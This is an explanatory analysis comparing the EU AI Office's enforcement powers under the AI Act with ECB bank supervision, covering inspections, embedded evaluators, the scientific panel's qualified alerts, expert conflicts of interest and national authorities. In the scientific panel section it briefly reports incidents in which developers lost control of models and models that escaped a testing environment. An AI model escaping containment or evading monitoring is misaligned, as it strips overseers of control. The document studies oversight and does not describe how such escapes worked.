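Imagine a developer that trains its models at a laboratory in California and has a sales office in Dublin. It sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, so the AI Office supervises both. What the office can do depends on which of the two it is investigating:

| What the AI Office wants to do | Case about the chatbot | Case about the model |
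|---|---|---|
| Enter the Dublin office, copy records and seal rooms | Yes, with a judge's permission if Irish law requires it | No express power |
| Enter the California laboratory | No | No |
| Get documents from California | By formal request | By formal request |
| Test the technology | It can order access to the system | It can demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure |

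The AI Office could demand that a developer across the Atlantic hand over its model weights, the developer's most valuable secret, but it couldn't force anyone to let it inspect files at an office in Dublin.

Even in the chatbot case, inspectors might learn less than they hoped from the Dublin office. They would find sales contracts, marketing claims and customer complaints, but the people who built the chatbot are in California. If the office belonged to a separate sales company, the developer might also argue that the premises don't count as its own.

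The inspectors' best way to see the laboratory's records might be through the firm's office computers. Article 75a(4) lets them examine data "irrespective of the medium" that stores it. If a salesperson in Dublin can open the laboratory's incident reports on a laptop, the inspectors have a decent argument that they can read them too. In a similar dispute in 2024, Commission inspectors investigating foreign subsidies visited the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision, and the court's president refused. That was only an interim ruling under a different law, but it suggests that firms can't always keep data from inspectors by storing it abroad.

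The AI Office probably can't use its general powers as a market surveillance authority to enter the California laboratory. Those powers include entering a company's premises, and the general law doesn't repeat the words "located in the Union". Under recital 33 of the Digital Omnibus, however, where the new articles limit a type of power, the office may not use a related general power to get around those limits. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret laws, and this one is unusually direct. The office can still use general powers that the new articles don't limit.

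Article 75a(4) would not let the AI Office open a case about the chatbot in order to enter the Dublin office and look for evidence about the model. It allows inspections only for tasks under its own section of the Act, and the rules on models are in a different section. Recital 33 doesn't quite cover this situation, because it deals with powers over AI systems.

In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a similar tactic in a competition case, annulling two inspection decisions against Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. Before an earlier inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that the decision ordering that inspection didn't mention, and they found documents about it.

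If an inspection genuinely aimed at the chatbot happened to turn up evidence about the model, the AI Office could argue that it may use that evidence, or at least that it may ask the developer for the same documents in a new request about the model. The basis would be Article 75a(8), which limits the use of the information to the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including its rules on models.

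The ECB might be able to enter the Dublin office more easily than AI Office staff investigating the model could. If an Irish bank had outsourced part of its work to the developer, Article 12 of the SSM regulation would let the ECB inspect the developer as a service provider, though only for bank supervision. To inspect the developer in California, the ECB would need the consent of the local authorities.

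EU law allows the EU's securities markets agency to inspect certain clearing houses outside the Union, according to ESMA's *Article 25h On-site inspections*. The limit in Article 75a(4) was therefore a choice by EU lawmakers, although inspecting a firm in California against the US government's wishes would be difficult whatever the AI Act said.

### Could outside evaluators work inside AI developers?

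On 27 November 2026 the AI Office asked experts for proposals on *embedded evaluations*, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments by qualified outsiders who have extended, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents. It cites proposals from organisations including GovAI, which researches AI policy, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

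Embedded evaluators could make up for much of the missing inspection power. Under the evaluation regulation, the Commission can get employee-level access to a model, but embedded evaluators would also have access to the employees. They might see models that the company uses only internally, which the AI Act doesn't always cover. They could also notice a problem while the developer was still training a model, well before any model report reached the AI Office.

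Evaluators stationed at an AI developer would resemble the OCC's resident examiners in some ways, but they would not be public officials. An examiner works for the supervisor and can report a problem to it without asking the bank, whereas an evaluator under contract with the developer may need permission to tell anyone about one. The European Commission asks what evaluators should be allowed to publish, when a developer may delay or remove parts of a report, and whether the report should indicate if the missing parts affect its conclusions. It also asks whether evaluators should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals.

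AI evaluators, like bank examiners, could become too familiar with the firms they assess, and the call mentions rotation and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards. The problem may be worse for AI evaluators because a developer that pays for an evaluation can choose a friendlier evaluator next time, while a bank can't choose its examiner.

Past work inside a developer could also make it harder for an evaluator to work for the European Commission. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office may therefore have the most reason to turn down the people who know a developer best from the inside.

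The call for proposals doesn't create a right to place anyone inside a company. Unless legislators add one, embedded evaluations that include access to staff and internal documents will depend largely on developers' consent. A developer with something to hide has the least reason to agree, whereas a bank in the same position would still have to let the ECB's inspectors in.

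## What does the scientific panel add, and do bank supervisors have an equivalent?

The scientific panel is a group of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office and can formally warn it about a dangerous model. The SSM has no group like it. The closest counterpart in banking is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which warns governments and supervisors about dangers to the financial system as a whole. When the ESRB recommends a response, the recipients have to follow it or explain why they won't. The AI Office can close a warning from the panel without giving a reason.

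### Who sits on the panel?

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains its detailed rules. The Commission chooses the members from people who answer a public call. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Under the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one relevant area, such as model testing, cyberattacks or the measurement of computing power.

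The panel must also have between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 out of 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had pressured the Commission into these quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise.

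The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members on 1 June 2026. The Commission largely kept to the quotas. By the nationalities on its list, every EU country has at least one member, and 49 of the 60 members come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The quotas clearly didn't keep out all the specialists Zenner wanted, although the list doesn't show who narrowly missed a place.

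The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act.

The panel depends on the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run its secretariat and must agree to its rules of procedure. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. A member who wants a second term might also hesitate to embarrass the AI Office. The chair of the SSM's Supervisory Board serves a single five-year term, so doesn't have this problem.

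### What the panel has done so far

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The members also discussed "recursive self-improvement" (AI that helps to build better AI) and whether people can still monitor the newest models.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the chair presented the panel's work to the AI Board on 18 November. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and began planning its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

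None of this required the panel's formal powers. Informal advice may well be its main use, because a unit that had 36 people just before enforcement began can now ask 60 specialists difficult questions.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest formal power is the *qualified alert* under Article 90 of the Act. Suppose some members suspect that a new model can help people attack power grids. An alert would go through six steps:

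1. **Grounds.** There are two, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The members worried about power grids would use the first.
2. **Evidence.** Members can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. If three of them want a hearing with outsiders, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.
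3. **Vote.** A majority of all members must agree, which means 31 out of 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.
4. **Content.** The alert must give a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure interface.
5. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require measures. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks run only from the day the alert is complete.
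6. **Follow-up.** If the office goes ahead, it must first inform the AI Board, and three panel members then advise on the measures. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk. If the office decides against using its powers, it closes the alert.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but this power may be hard to use for an alert. The request must come from a *rapporteur*, the member in charge of a task, with the support of a third of the panel. The Commission or the secretariat appoints rapporteurs, so members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have one. They would then have to rely on public information or ask for a rapporteur to be appointed first.

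They would also be unpaid, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. It does cover members' travel expenses.

The European Commission's rules don't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, even though 31 experts may have just voted that a model is dangerous. This is odd, because the office must give reasons if it refuses to request documents for the panel or turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The office doesn't have to tell the AI Board about the closure either, and panel members' confidentiality duties could make it difficult for them to complain in public.

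An alert also gives the Commission few new powers, since it can already demand documents and evaluate models without one. The panel's main leverage is the deadline, because after an alert the office must decide within two weeks on something it might otherwise leave for months.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, and its accounts of the October and November meetings mention none. The panel may have issued one confidentially, since the rules don't clearly require publication. But an alert about last summer's break-ins would have achieved little once the Commission was already questioning both companies. It could also have been open to legal doubt. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

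### Who can evaluate a model for the Commission?

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and its July 2026 regulation gives it three ways to find them. It can publish a call and build a standing list from the responses, use public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment is probably the quickest because the Commission already has the panel members' declarations of interest.

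The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. Contracts with the developer's competitors count too, which makes sense because someone who has worked for OpenAI could be too soft on OpenAI or too hard on Anthropic.

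Under the 12-month look-back, if a researcher's contract with Anthropic ended eight months ago, the Commission must take it into account but can still appoint her. If it ended 18 months ago, the Commission may consider it but doesn't have to. The Commission would probably still find out about the contract, because evaluators must make the same kind of declaration as panel members, and the panel's form covers the previous five years.

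A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. A lower standard would let a provider delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

When a panel member takes on an evaluation, the Commission must check whether this would compromise the member's current work for the panel. It has no express duty to check whether the panel work would compromise the evaluation, so an expert who helped to write an alert about a model could later test it. The developer could then reasonably complain that the expert had already made up their mind.

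Developers also hire outside evaluators themselves, to meet their own duties under the Act and the code of practice. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, and the office says its views may change. Financial independence will be the hardest part to score, since the developer normally pays the evaluator.

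### How the Systemic Risk Board issues warnings

The EU set up the ESRB in 2010 because supervisors who watched banks one at a time had missed dangers building up across the financial system. If every bank in a country lends too much against overpriced houses, each bank can look healthy until prices fall and they all lose money at once.

The ESRB's General Board decides on warnings and recommendations. It consists mostly of central bankers and financial regulators, with the ECB's president as chair. A *warning* describes a danger, while a *recommendation* also sets out what governments or authorities should do about it and by when. The board can also send either to the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor.

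Article 17 of the ESRB's founding regulation requires recipients of a recommendation to report what they have done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the answer inadequate, it informs the Council and Parliament. A government can still refuse, but it must defend its refusal to other governments.

The board used both tools on housing. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. By 2019 it thought that six of them, including Sweden and the Netherlands, had not done enough, so it sent recommendations to those six. Three years is a long gap between a warning and a demand for an explanation, although housing bubbles usually grow more slowly than AI capabilities.

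| | Qualified alert | ESRB recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 60 outside experts | Mostly central bankers and regulators |
| Majority needed | More than half of all members | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Subject | One AI model | A danger to the financial system |
| Recipient | The AI Office | Governments, EU bodies or supervisors |
| Time to respond | Two weeks from a complete alert | A deadline in each recommendation |
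| Duty to explain inaction | None in the rules | Yes |

The ESRB also has an Advisory Scientific Committee, with 15 outside experts. It publishes its own reports, such as *Is Europe Overbanked?* in 2014. Its chair and two vice-chairs vote on the General Board, but the national central banks have 27 votes to their three. The committee can't issue a warning by itself, whereas the scientific panel can if its members agree.

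The AI Act could easily adopt the duty to explain. The AI Office already has to evaluate every alert and reach a decision, so writing down its reasons would add perhaps a few days' work. The Office could give the panel a confidential version if publication would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

### Why no panel warns the ECB about individual banks

The ECB does use outsiders. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman helped it review banks' balance sheets before it took over supervision, and consultants join some of its inspection teams but can't lead them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an outside expert can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf.

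The outside experts on the ECB's Administrative Board of Review act only when someone affected by a decision asks them to. The scientific panel can single out one firm's product without a complaint and make the supervisor decide by a deadline whether to act, a power that nobody in the SSM has.

Bank supervisors need such a panel less because they already employ most of the relevant experts and outsiders rarely see a bank's confidential data. A panel would also be dangerous. If 60 experts voted that a named bank was in trouble and one of them told a journalist, the leak could start a panic that ruined the bank even if it was sound. A leaked alert about an AI model could hurt the developer's sales, but it wouldn't normally cause the problem the experts had warned about.

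### Can experts who have worked with developers be impartial?

The people who know the most advanced models best have often worked for the companies that make them. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before their release. The Commission presumably wanted them partly for this experience.

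Zenner thinks such ties are acceptable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues instead that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. The ICCL wanted experts with conflicts to join the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry representatives. It also warned that developers could challenge decisions in court if the panel wasn't impartial, as a drug company had successfully done over a medicine in March 2024.

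The actual rules are closer to Zenner's position. While on the panel, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, current shareholdings above €10,000 in any one company, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. The declarations are public. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify someone, but the Commission can refuse to appoint them or keep them out of certain meetings and votes.

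For example, a member who left a developer in 2024 with €2 million in shares would have to declare them, and Commission officials would then decide whether she could vote on an alert about that company. It's hard to see how they could let her vote, but the rules leave the decision to them.

It is less clear how the ban on contracts applies when a developer has a contract with a member's employer. Much outside testing is done under such contracts, which could give a member a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Most of the panel's members work in academia, but that doesn't entirely solve the problem, because AI companies have invested heavily in universities, as ICCL points out.

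Zenner's argument works reasonably well for alerts, because one biased member has only one vote out of 60. It works much less well for evaluations, where a few people might do all the testing and other members can't outvote a badly designed test. The Commission would be wise to follow ICCL on evaluations and reject anyone with recent ties to the developer, even though the 12-month rule doesn't require it. That would leave a smaller pool of experts, some of them less familiar with the model.

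The rules also don't cover what members do after they leave. A member whose term ends in June 2028 could start work at a developer the next day, while an ECB supervisor who joined a bank that quickly would face a conflict-of-interest check.

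## How is the work divided with national authorities?

National authorities supervise the euro area's smaller banks on the ECB's behalf and must follow its instructions. EU law divides AI supervision by product. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems under their own powers.

### Who supervises the smaller banks?

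According to the ECB's annual report, the participating countries had 1,828 less significant banks in the third quarter of 2025, counting each group once. Of these, 77% were in Germany and Austria. Many are regional savings banks or cooperatives. Less significant banks hold more than a third of each country's banking assets in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta, compared with 1.5% in France. The German supervisor therefore oversees a large sector itself, while the French supervisor probably exerts most of its influence through the joint supervisory teams and its vote on the Supervisory Board.

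National supervisors review smaller banks, set their capital requirements and take most decisions about them. Under Article 6 of the SSM regulation, the supervisors must tell the ECB about important procedures and send it drafts of important decisions. The ECB can comment on a draft, issue guidelines and general instructions, or send its own inspectors to a bank.

In December 2025, for example, the ECB adopted a guideline it had drafted with the national supervisors on old bad loans at smaller banks. A Bavarian savings bank that has set aside too little money for such loans still deals with the German supervisor, but that supervisor follows an approach common to all the participating countries.

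If guidelines and comments are not enough, Article 6(5) lets the ECB take over the bank's supervision. It can do this at any time, at the national supervisor's request or on its own initiative after consulting that supervisor. The takeover must be necessary for applying high supervisory standards consistently, but the bank doesn't have to be in trouble.

Until its 2025 review of which banks count as significant, the European Central Bank (ECB) used this power to supervise Revolut's Lithuanian holding company and the Dutch company RBS Holdings. According to The Next Web's *The ECB moved to rein in Revolut's 'self-guided missiles'* (2026), the ECB also stopped Revolut from launching new products across the European Economic Area in 2025 because it was worried about how quickly the company approved them. If the ECB had not taken over supervision, Lithuania's central bank would have had to confront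 a company with assets worth more than 20% of the country's GDP.

Even for the largest banks, national authorities still set some of the capital buffers that protect a country's whole banking system, such as one that rises during a lending boom. They must give the ECB ten working days' notice, and if it objects, they only have to consider its reasons. The ECB can also raise a buffer itself, but it can't lower one. If a national authority chose 0.5%, the ECB could set 1% but not zero. This makes sense if the main worry is that governments will be too lenient with their own banks.

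### The L-Bank case

The German state of Baden-Württemberg owns a development bank, the Landeskreditbank, or L-Bank. In 2014 the ECB classified it as significant because its assets exceeded €30 billion. To stay under German supervision, L-Bank relied on an exception for "particular circumstances". It argued that it was low-risk and that German supervision would work at least as well as the ECB's.

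L-Bank also argued more broadly that the Council had given the ECB exclusive power only over significant banks, and that national authorities had kept their own power over the rest.

The General Court of the European Union (2017) rejected this and described national supervision of smaller banks as a "decentralised implementation of an exclusive competence of the ECB". L-Bank appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). The judges cited Article 4 of the SSM regulation, which makes the ECB "exclusively competent" for its supervisory tasks at "all" banks in the participating countries, whatever their size. National supervisors help the ECB carry out those tasks at smaller banks, under its control.

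The Court also read the exception narrowly. A bank above the threshold has to show that national supervision would achieve the regulation's aims better than ECB supervision. L-Bank had mostly argued that German supervision was good enough, which would not meet this test even if true. The ECB doesn't have to compare the two supervisors for every large bank.

Anzini (2019), in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, calls the Court's view of national powers unconvincing. She stresses that bank supervision is part of the EU's internal market policy, where the EU and its member states normally share power. The law professor Tobias Tröger criticises the 2017 ruling in SAFE's *The judgement in the case of L-Bank is unsatisfactory*.

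The wording of the regulation gives the critics some support. Article 4 grants the ECB its exclusive tasks "within the framework of Article 6", and Article 6 makes national supervisors "responsible" for smaller banks. But the ECB can take over the supervision of any smaller bank, which fits the Court's reading better, because such a power would be strange if national supervisors had kept an independent power over those banks.

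The ruling may have affected L-Bank only briefly. Andersen's *L-Bank Subject to ECB Supervision* predicted that an imminent change in EU banking law would end the ECB's direct supervision of the bank. The ruling has lasting consequences for other banks, because a national supervisor can't reject an ECB guideline by arguing that it alone is responsible for supervising smaller banks.

### What if a national AI authority does nothing?

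The AI Act has no equivalent of the ECB's power to take over supervision from national authorities. A bank that grows large enough moves to ECB supervision, but if a start-up unrelated to OpenAI builds a recruitment tool on GPT-5, a national authority normally keeps supervising the tool even if half of Europe's employers use it.

If one country's authority orders the start-up to withdraw its tool and another country objects, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. But if the national authority ignores the tool, the Commission can't take over its supervision. It could sue the country for failing to apply EU law, but that usually takes years.

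Inaction is a realistic worry because many countries were slow to set up their authorities. By 2 August 2025, each had to name at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority also serves as the country's single point of contact. Marcelin reported that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

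A country missing from the list may have chosen an authority but not completed the formalities, and the list has probably grown since March. But in July the European Parliament and Council cited the delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems.

### What did governments want?

A Council of the EU working paper collects comments that 21 governments made in February 2026 on a draft of the Digital Omnibus. Seven began with general remarks, mostly about deadlines and a proposed ban on AI-generated intimate images. None of the seven objected to the AI Office's new powers in those remarks. This is weak evidence of support, since Germany and Estonia called their views preliminary.

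Ireland wanted the negotiators to consider a German suggestion to give countries more time to set up their authorities. The alternative was for the Commission to wait before starting legal action against late countries. The final law didn't extend the deadline for naming authorities.

Ireland also asked for a definition of "financial institution". The definition would directly affect the AI Office's powers, because there is an exception for certain systems from financial institutions. The final law kept the exception but didn't add the definition, so a company on the edge of the financial sector may be able to dispute who supervises it.

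The other exceptions, such as those for the police and the courts, probably show more clearly which powers governments wanted to keep, since governments tend to be reluctant to give up powers in these areas. However, Parliament also had to agree to these exceptions.

### Advice on the AI Board and votes on the Supervisory Board

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate their work, but it doesn't decide cases. The AI Office attends as an observer.

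The AI Office has to consult the 27 national representatives before it evaluates an AI model, but it can go ahead even if they all object. On the SSM's Supervisory Board, 14 of the 21 national representatives could block a draft decision on a bank, because the board's other 13 members couldn't form a majority.

A committee of representatives from national governments votes on some of the Commission's detailed rules on AI, such as those on how to evaluate a model. But it doesn't vote on whether to evaluate a particular model or fine a particular company.

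Giving the AI Board votes on individual cases would have drawbacks. The French representative might be reluctant to support measures against the French developer Mistral, for example, although one vote in 27 wouldn't protect the company. Decisions would also take longer. But national authorities that had helped make a decision would probably be more willing to lend staff and help carry it out. The ECB depends on this kind of goodwill, and the AI Office may come to need it too.

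### How can a national authority get the AI Office to act?

Suppose a model developer runs a companion chatbot on its own model, and the Dutch authority suspects that the chatbot illegally pressures lonely teenagers into spending money. The authority can't open its own case under the AI Act because the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for this system, but it can send the office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a).

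The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it may have broken. It needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion and must go through the country's single point of contact, which is a problem for any country that hasn't named one. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If the Dutch sent their request on 1 March, they should have an answer by 1 July. If the office took the case, it would have to keep them informed of major developments.

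The scientific panel gets a faster answer to a qualified alert, within two weeks, but has no right to an explanation. Four months is a long wait if teenagers are losing money. The office can act sooner and must reply without undue delay, but Dutch authorities can't order a temporary stop while they wait.

Article 75a(2) allows a second, looser kind of request. An authority needs only "reason to suspect" a breach, and the article sets no required contents or deadline. It isn't clear why the legislators included both kinds. The first is the better choice for an authority that wants a guaranteed answer.

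The AI Office also has duties towards national authorities:

- It must pass on reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.
- It must send that country's authority a copy of any request for information.
- Before it restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the authority for each market affected.

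The notice before a withdrawal doesn't give a country a veto, and Article 75(1d) sets no minimum notice period. If the AI Office decided to withdraw the companion chatbot from the whole EU, it might tell the 27 authorities only shortly beforehand. Even a few days' notice would help an authority whose country's government or hospitals used the system.

The AI Office can in turn ask a market surveillance authority to inspect a company in the authority's own country on the office's behalf. The national inspectors would speak the local language and might already know the company. But they would use their powers under national law, so the same inspection could go further in one country than in another. Under Article 75a(5), the authority "may" carry out the inspection, while Article 75(1b) requires authorities to give the office "necessary" assistance. An authority with few inspectors could probably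 argue that it had to help but didn't have to carry out the whole inspection.

Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the duty to cooperate but wanted a clear role for themselves. Articles 75 and 75a don't name them, although a chatbot that profiles teenagers would almost certainly raise data protection questions too.

### Could lent experts become a joint supervisory team?

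Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint experts, auditors and "investigative teams" from national authorities, if those authorities agree. It can use them to monitor whether companies comply, without waiting for a suspected breach. In principle, the office could assemble a permanent group of its own staff and Irish and French officials to monitor ChatGPT.

Such a group would look quite like a joint supervisory team (JST), but it would have a weaker legal basis:

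| | Joint supervisory team | Team with lent national staff |
|---|---|---|
| Must there be one? | Yes, for every significant bank | No |
| Can a national authority refuse to send staff? | No, though it negotiates how much of their time to give | Yes |
| Who gives instructions? | The ECB coordinator, on team business | Article 75a(7) doesn't specify |
| What does the team follow? | The whole banking group | AI systems under the AI Office, but not the models beneath them |
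| Do national authorities vote on the resulting decisions? | Yes, on the Supervisory Board | No |

The AI Office could settle some of these points in written agreements with the national authorities. An agreement could, for example, name a team leader and commit each authority to lend staff for three years. The costs the office reclaims from companies that break the rules might help pay for the team.

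The limit to AI systems is harder to get around. Article 75a(7) covers only the office's work under Article 75(1), so the team could study how ChatGPT treats its users but couldn't use this provision to examine the underlying GPT model. For models, the Commission could bring national officials to Brussels under its general scheme for temporary staff from national governments. They would then work for the Commission, which might be simpler than the JST's divided chain of command.

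National authorities may not have people to lend, since most AI authorities are new and need their few specialists at home. A small team for one or two widely used chatbots seems feasible within a few years, and it would help spot harms that look different in different languages. It would do much less to ease the AI Office's shortage of people who can test advanced models.

### Who enforces the AI Act inside a bank?

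A credit-scoring system that decides whether a person gets a loan is high-risk under the AI Act. When a bank uses one, Article 74(6) normally makes the country's financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the Act if the system is directly connected with the bank's financial services. A country can choose a different authority if it ensures coordination.

The ECB doesn't check or enforce compliance with the AI Act, even at the banks it supervises directly. In an own-initiative opinion on the Digital Omnibus, the European Central Bank (2026) took the view that these tasks fall outside its mandate, which is limited to the soundness of banks. The split between large and small banks therefore doesn't apply to enforcing the AI Act, and the same national authority can do so at both.

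The ECB still has its own reasons to look at AI, because a faulty system can cause losses and a bank that depends on one outside supplier may be unable to operate if that supplier fails. In July 2025 the ECB updated its guide to banks' internal models, partly to cover machine learning, and it planned to question banks about their AI strategies during 2026.

A large euro-area bank could therefore have three supervisors dealing with its AI:

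| Question | Who deals with it |
|---|---|
| Could the bank's AI cause serious losses or stop it from operating? | The ECB |
| Does its credit-scoring system comply with the AI Act? | The national financial supervisor, unless the country has chosen another authority |
| Does the general-purpose model behind one of its tools comply with the AI Act? | The AI Office |

### What the ECB wanted changed

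The ECB was mainly concerned about the exchange of information. Under Article 74(7), a national bank supervisor that enforces the AI Act must tell the ECB about anything it finds that may matter for the bank's soundness. The ECB wanted an explicit legal basis for sending information back, and wanted the reporting duty to cover AI authorities that aren't bank supervisors.

The AI Act lets a bank meet some of its duties for high-risk systems, such as monitoring how a system works, by following similar rules in financial law, which saves it from reporting the same thing twice. But the ECB points out that bank supervisors generally won't or can't check compliance with the AI Act. An ECB inspector might find that a bank barely monitors its credit-scoring system, which would undermine the bank's claim to have met the Act's monitoring requirement. Without a clear legal basis for sharing this finding,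 the inspector might be unable to tell the authority that enforces the Act.

The Digital Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged, although the ECB wanted it amended. The amendment would have had very few drawbacks, since both authorities already have duties of secrecy.

Second, two authorities can give a bank conflicting orders about the same technology. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but not the internal model a bank uses to calculate its capital needs. Banking law requires that model to play an essential role in approving loans, so it is closely linked to credit scoring.

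Suppose a customer's postcode helps predict whether they will repay. The ECB might object if the bank left it out, because the capital calculation would become less accurate, but the AI authority might object if the bank kept it in, because postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin. The two would probably also examine the models at different times, so the bank might satisfy one and have to start again months later for the other. The ECB admits that exchanging information wouldn't completely solve this, because the requirements may conflict.

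The ECB also asked the legislators to stop treating simple statistical methods as high-risk when banks use them on their own for credit scoring. Its main example was logistic regression, which can estimate the probability *p* that a borrower will default:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × debt

The bank estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from past loans. If *c* is 0.05 for every €1,000 of debt, another €10,000 of debt adds 0.5 to the right-hand side and multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65. Anyone with the formula can check this, whereas nobody can tell why a large neural network produced a given result by reading its millions of parameters.

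The ECB has a good argument about transparency, but a transparent formula can still discriminate. If a bank added postcodes, applicants from some areas would get worse scores. The main difference from an opaque model would be that an inspector could see exactly how much postcodes lowered them. The Digital Omnibus didn't change the Act's entry on credit scoring, although the Commission could clarify in its guidelines which methods count as AI.

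## How do supervisory colleges work, and when have they failed?

The ECB can overrule a national supervisor or take over the supervision of one of its banks. Nobody in a supervisory college has these powers, so the members have to persuade each other. This works reasonably well while the bank is healthy, but when it gets into serious trouble, each supervisor has reasons to protect its own country first.

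### Who sits in a college?

The home supervisor sets up and chairs the college. The detailed EU rules are in two regulations that replaced older rules on 28 August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) deals mainly with membership and information, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) with procedure.

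The home supervisor starts by mapping the banking group, which it must do again at least once a year. It lists the group's subsidiaries and branches, who supervises them and how much they matter. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, while a branch is legally part of the parent bank. The home supervisor then invites four kinds of members:

- the supervisors of the group's subsidiaries in other EU countries
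- the supervisors of countries where the group has a "significant" branch
- central banks that take part in supervising those subsidiaries or branches without being the official supervisor
- the European Banking Authority (EBA)

An authority that doesn't answer by the deadline becomes a member anyway. The home supervisor also invites observers, such as the authority that would wind up the group if it failed, and may limit their participation to the agenda items that concern them. Some observers come from outside the EU.

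The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) warns that members may share less information as a college grows, presumably because a supervisor will tell a few trusted colleagues things it wouldn't tell a large group. Some banks therefore have a small "core" college for the most important supervisors and a "universal" college for a wider group, which gets less detail.

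This is awkward for small countries. A foreign bank's subsidiary can be vital to the host country but barely matter to the parent or its supervisor (Ahmad Fontán, Beck and colleagues, 2019). If a group with €1 trillion in assets owns a subsidiary with €8 billion, the subsidiary is 0.8% of the group but could be the largest bank in a small country. Inside the EU, that country's supervisor gets a seat in the college whatever the subsidiary's size, and the home supervisor must keep it informed about the work of any smaller circle of supervisors.

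### What do the members do all year?

The members work under a written agreement, which the home supervisor drafts. The others can comment, and the home supervisor must explain, if necessary, why it did not adopt their suggestions. The agreement sets out what information the members exchange, how they keep it confidential and what they do in an emergency. It also describes the kind of bad news they must report immediately, since a loss that would ruin one bank may be trivial for another. The members can test the agreement in a simulated crisis.

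A college normally has to meet only once a year, in person or by video, so most contact happens between meetings. At least once a year, the supervisors exchange agreed figures that might give early warning of trouble. These cover capital, liquidity, bad loans, funding, profits and whether the bank has lent too much to a few borrowers.

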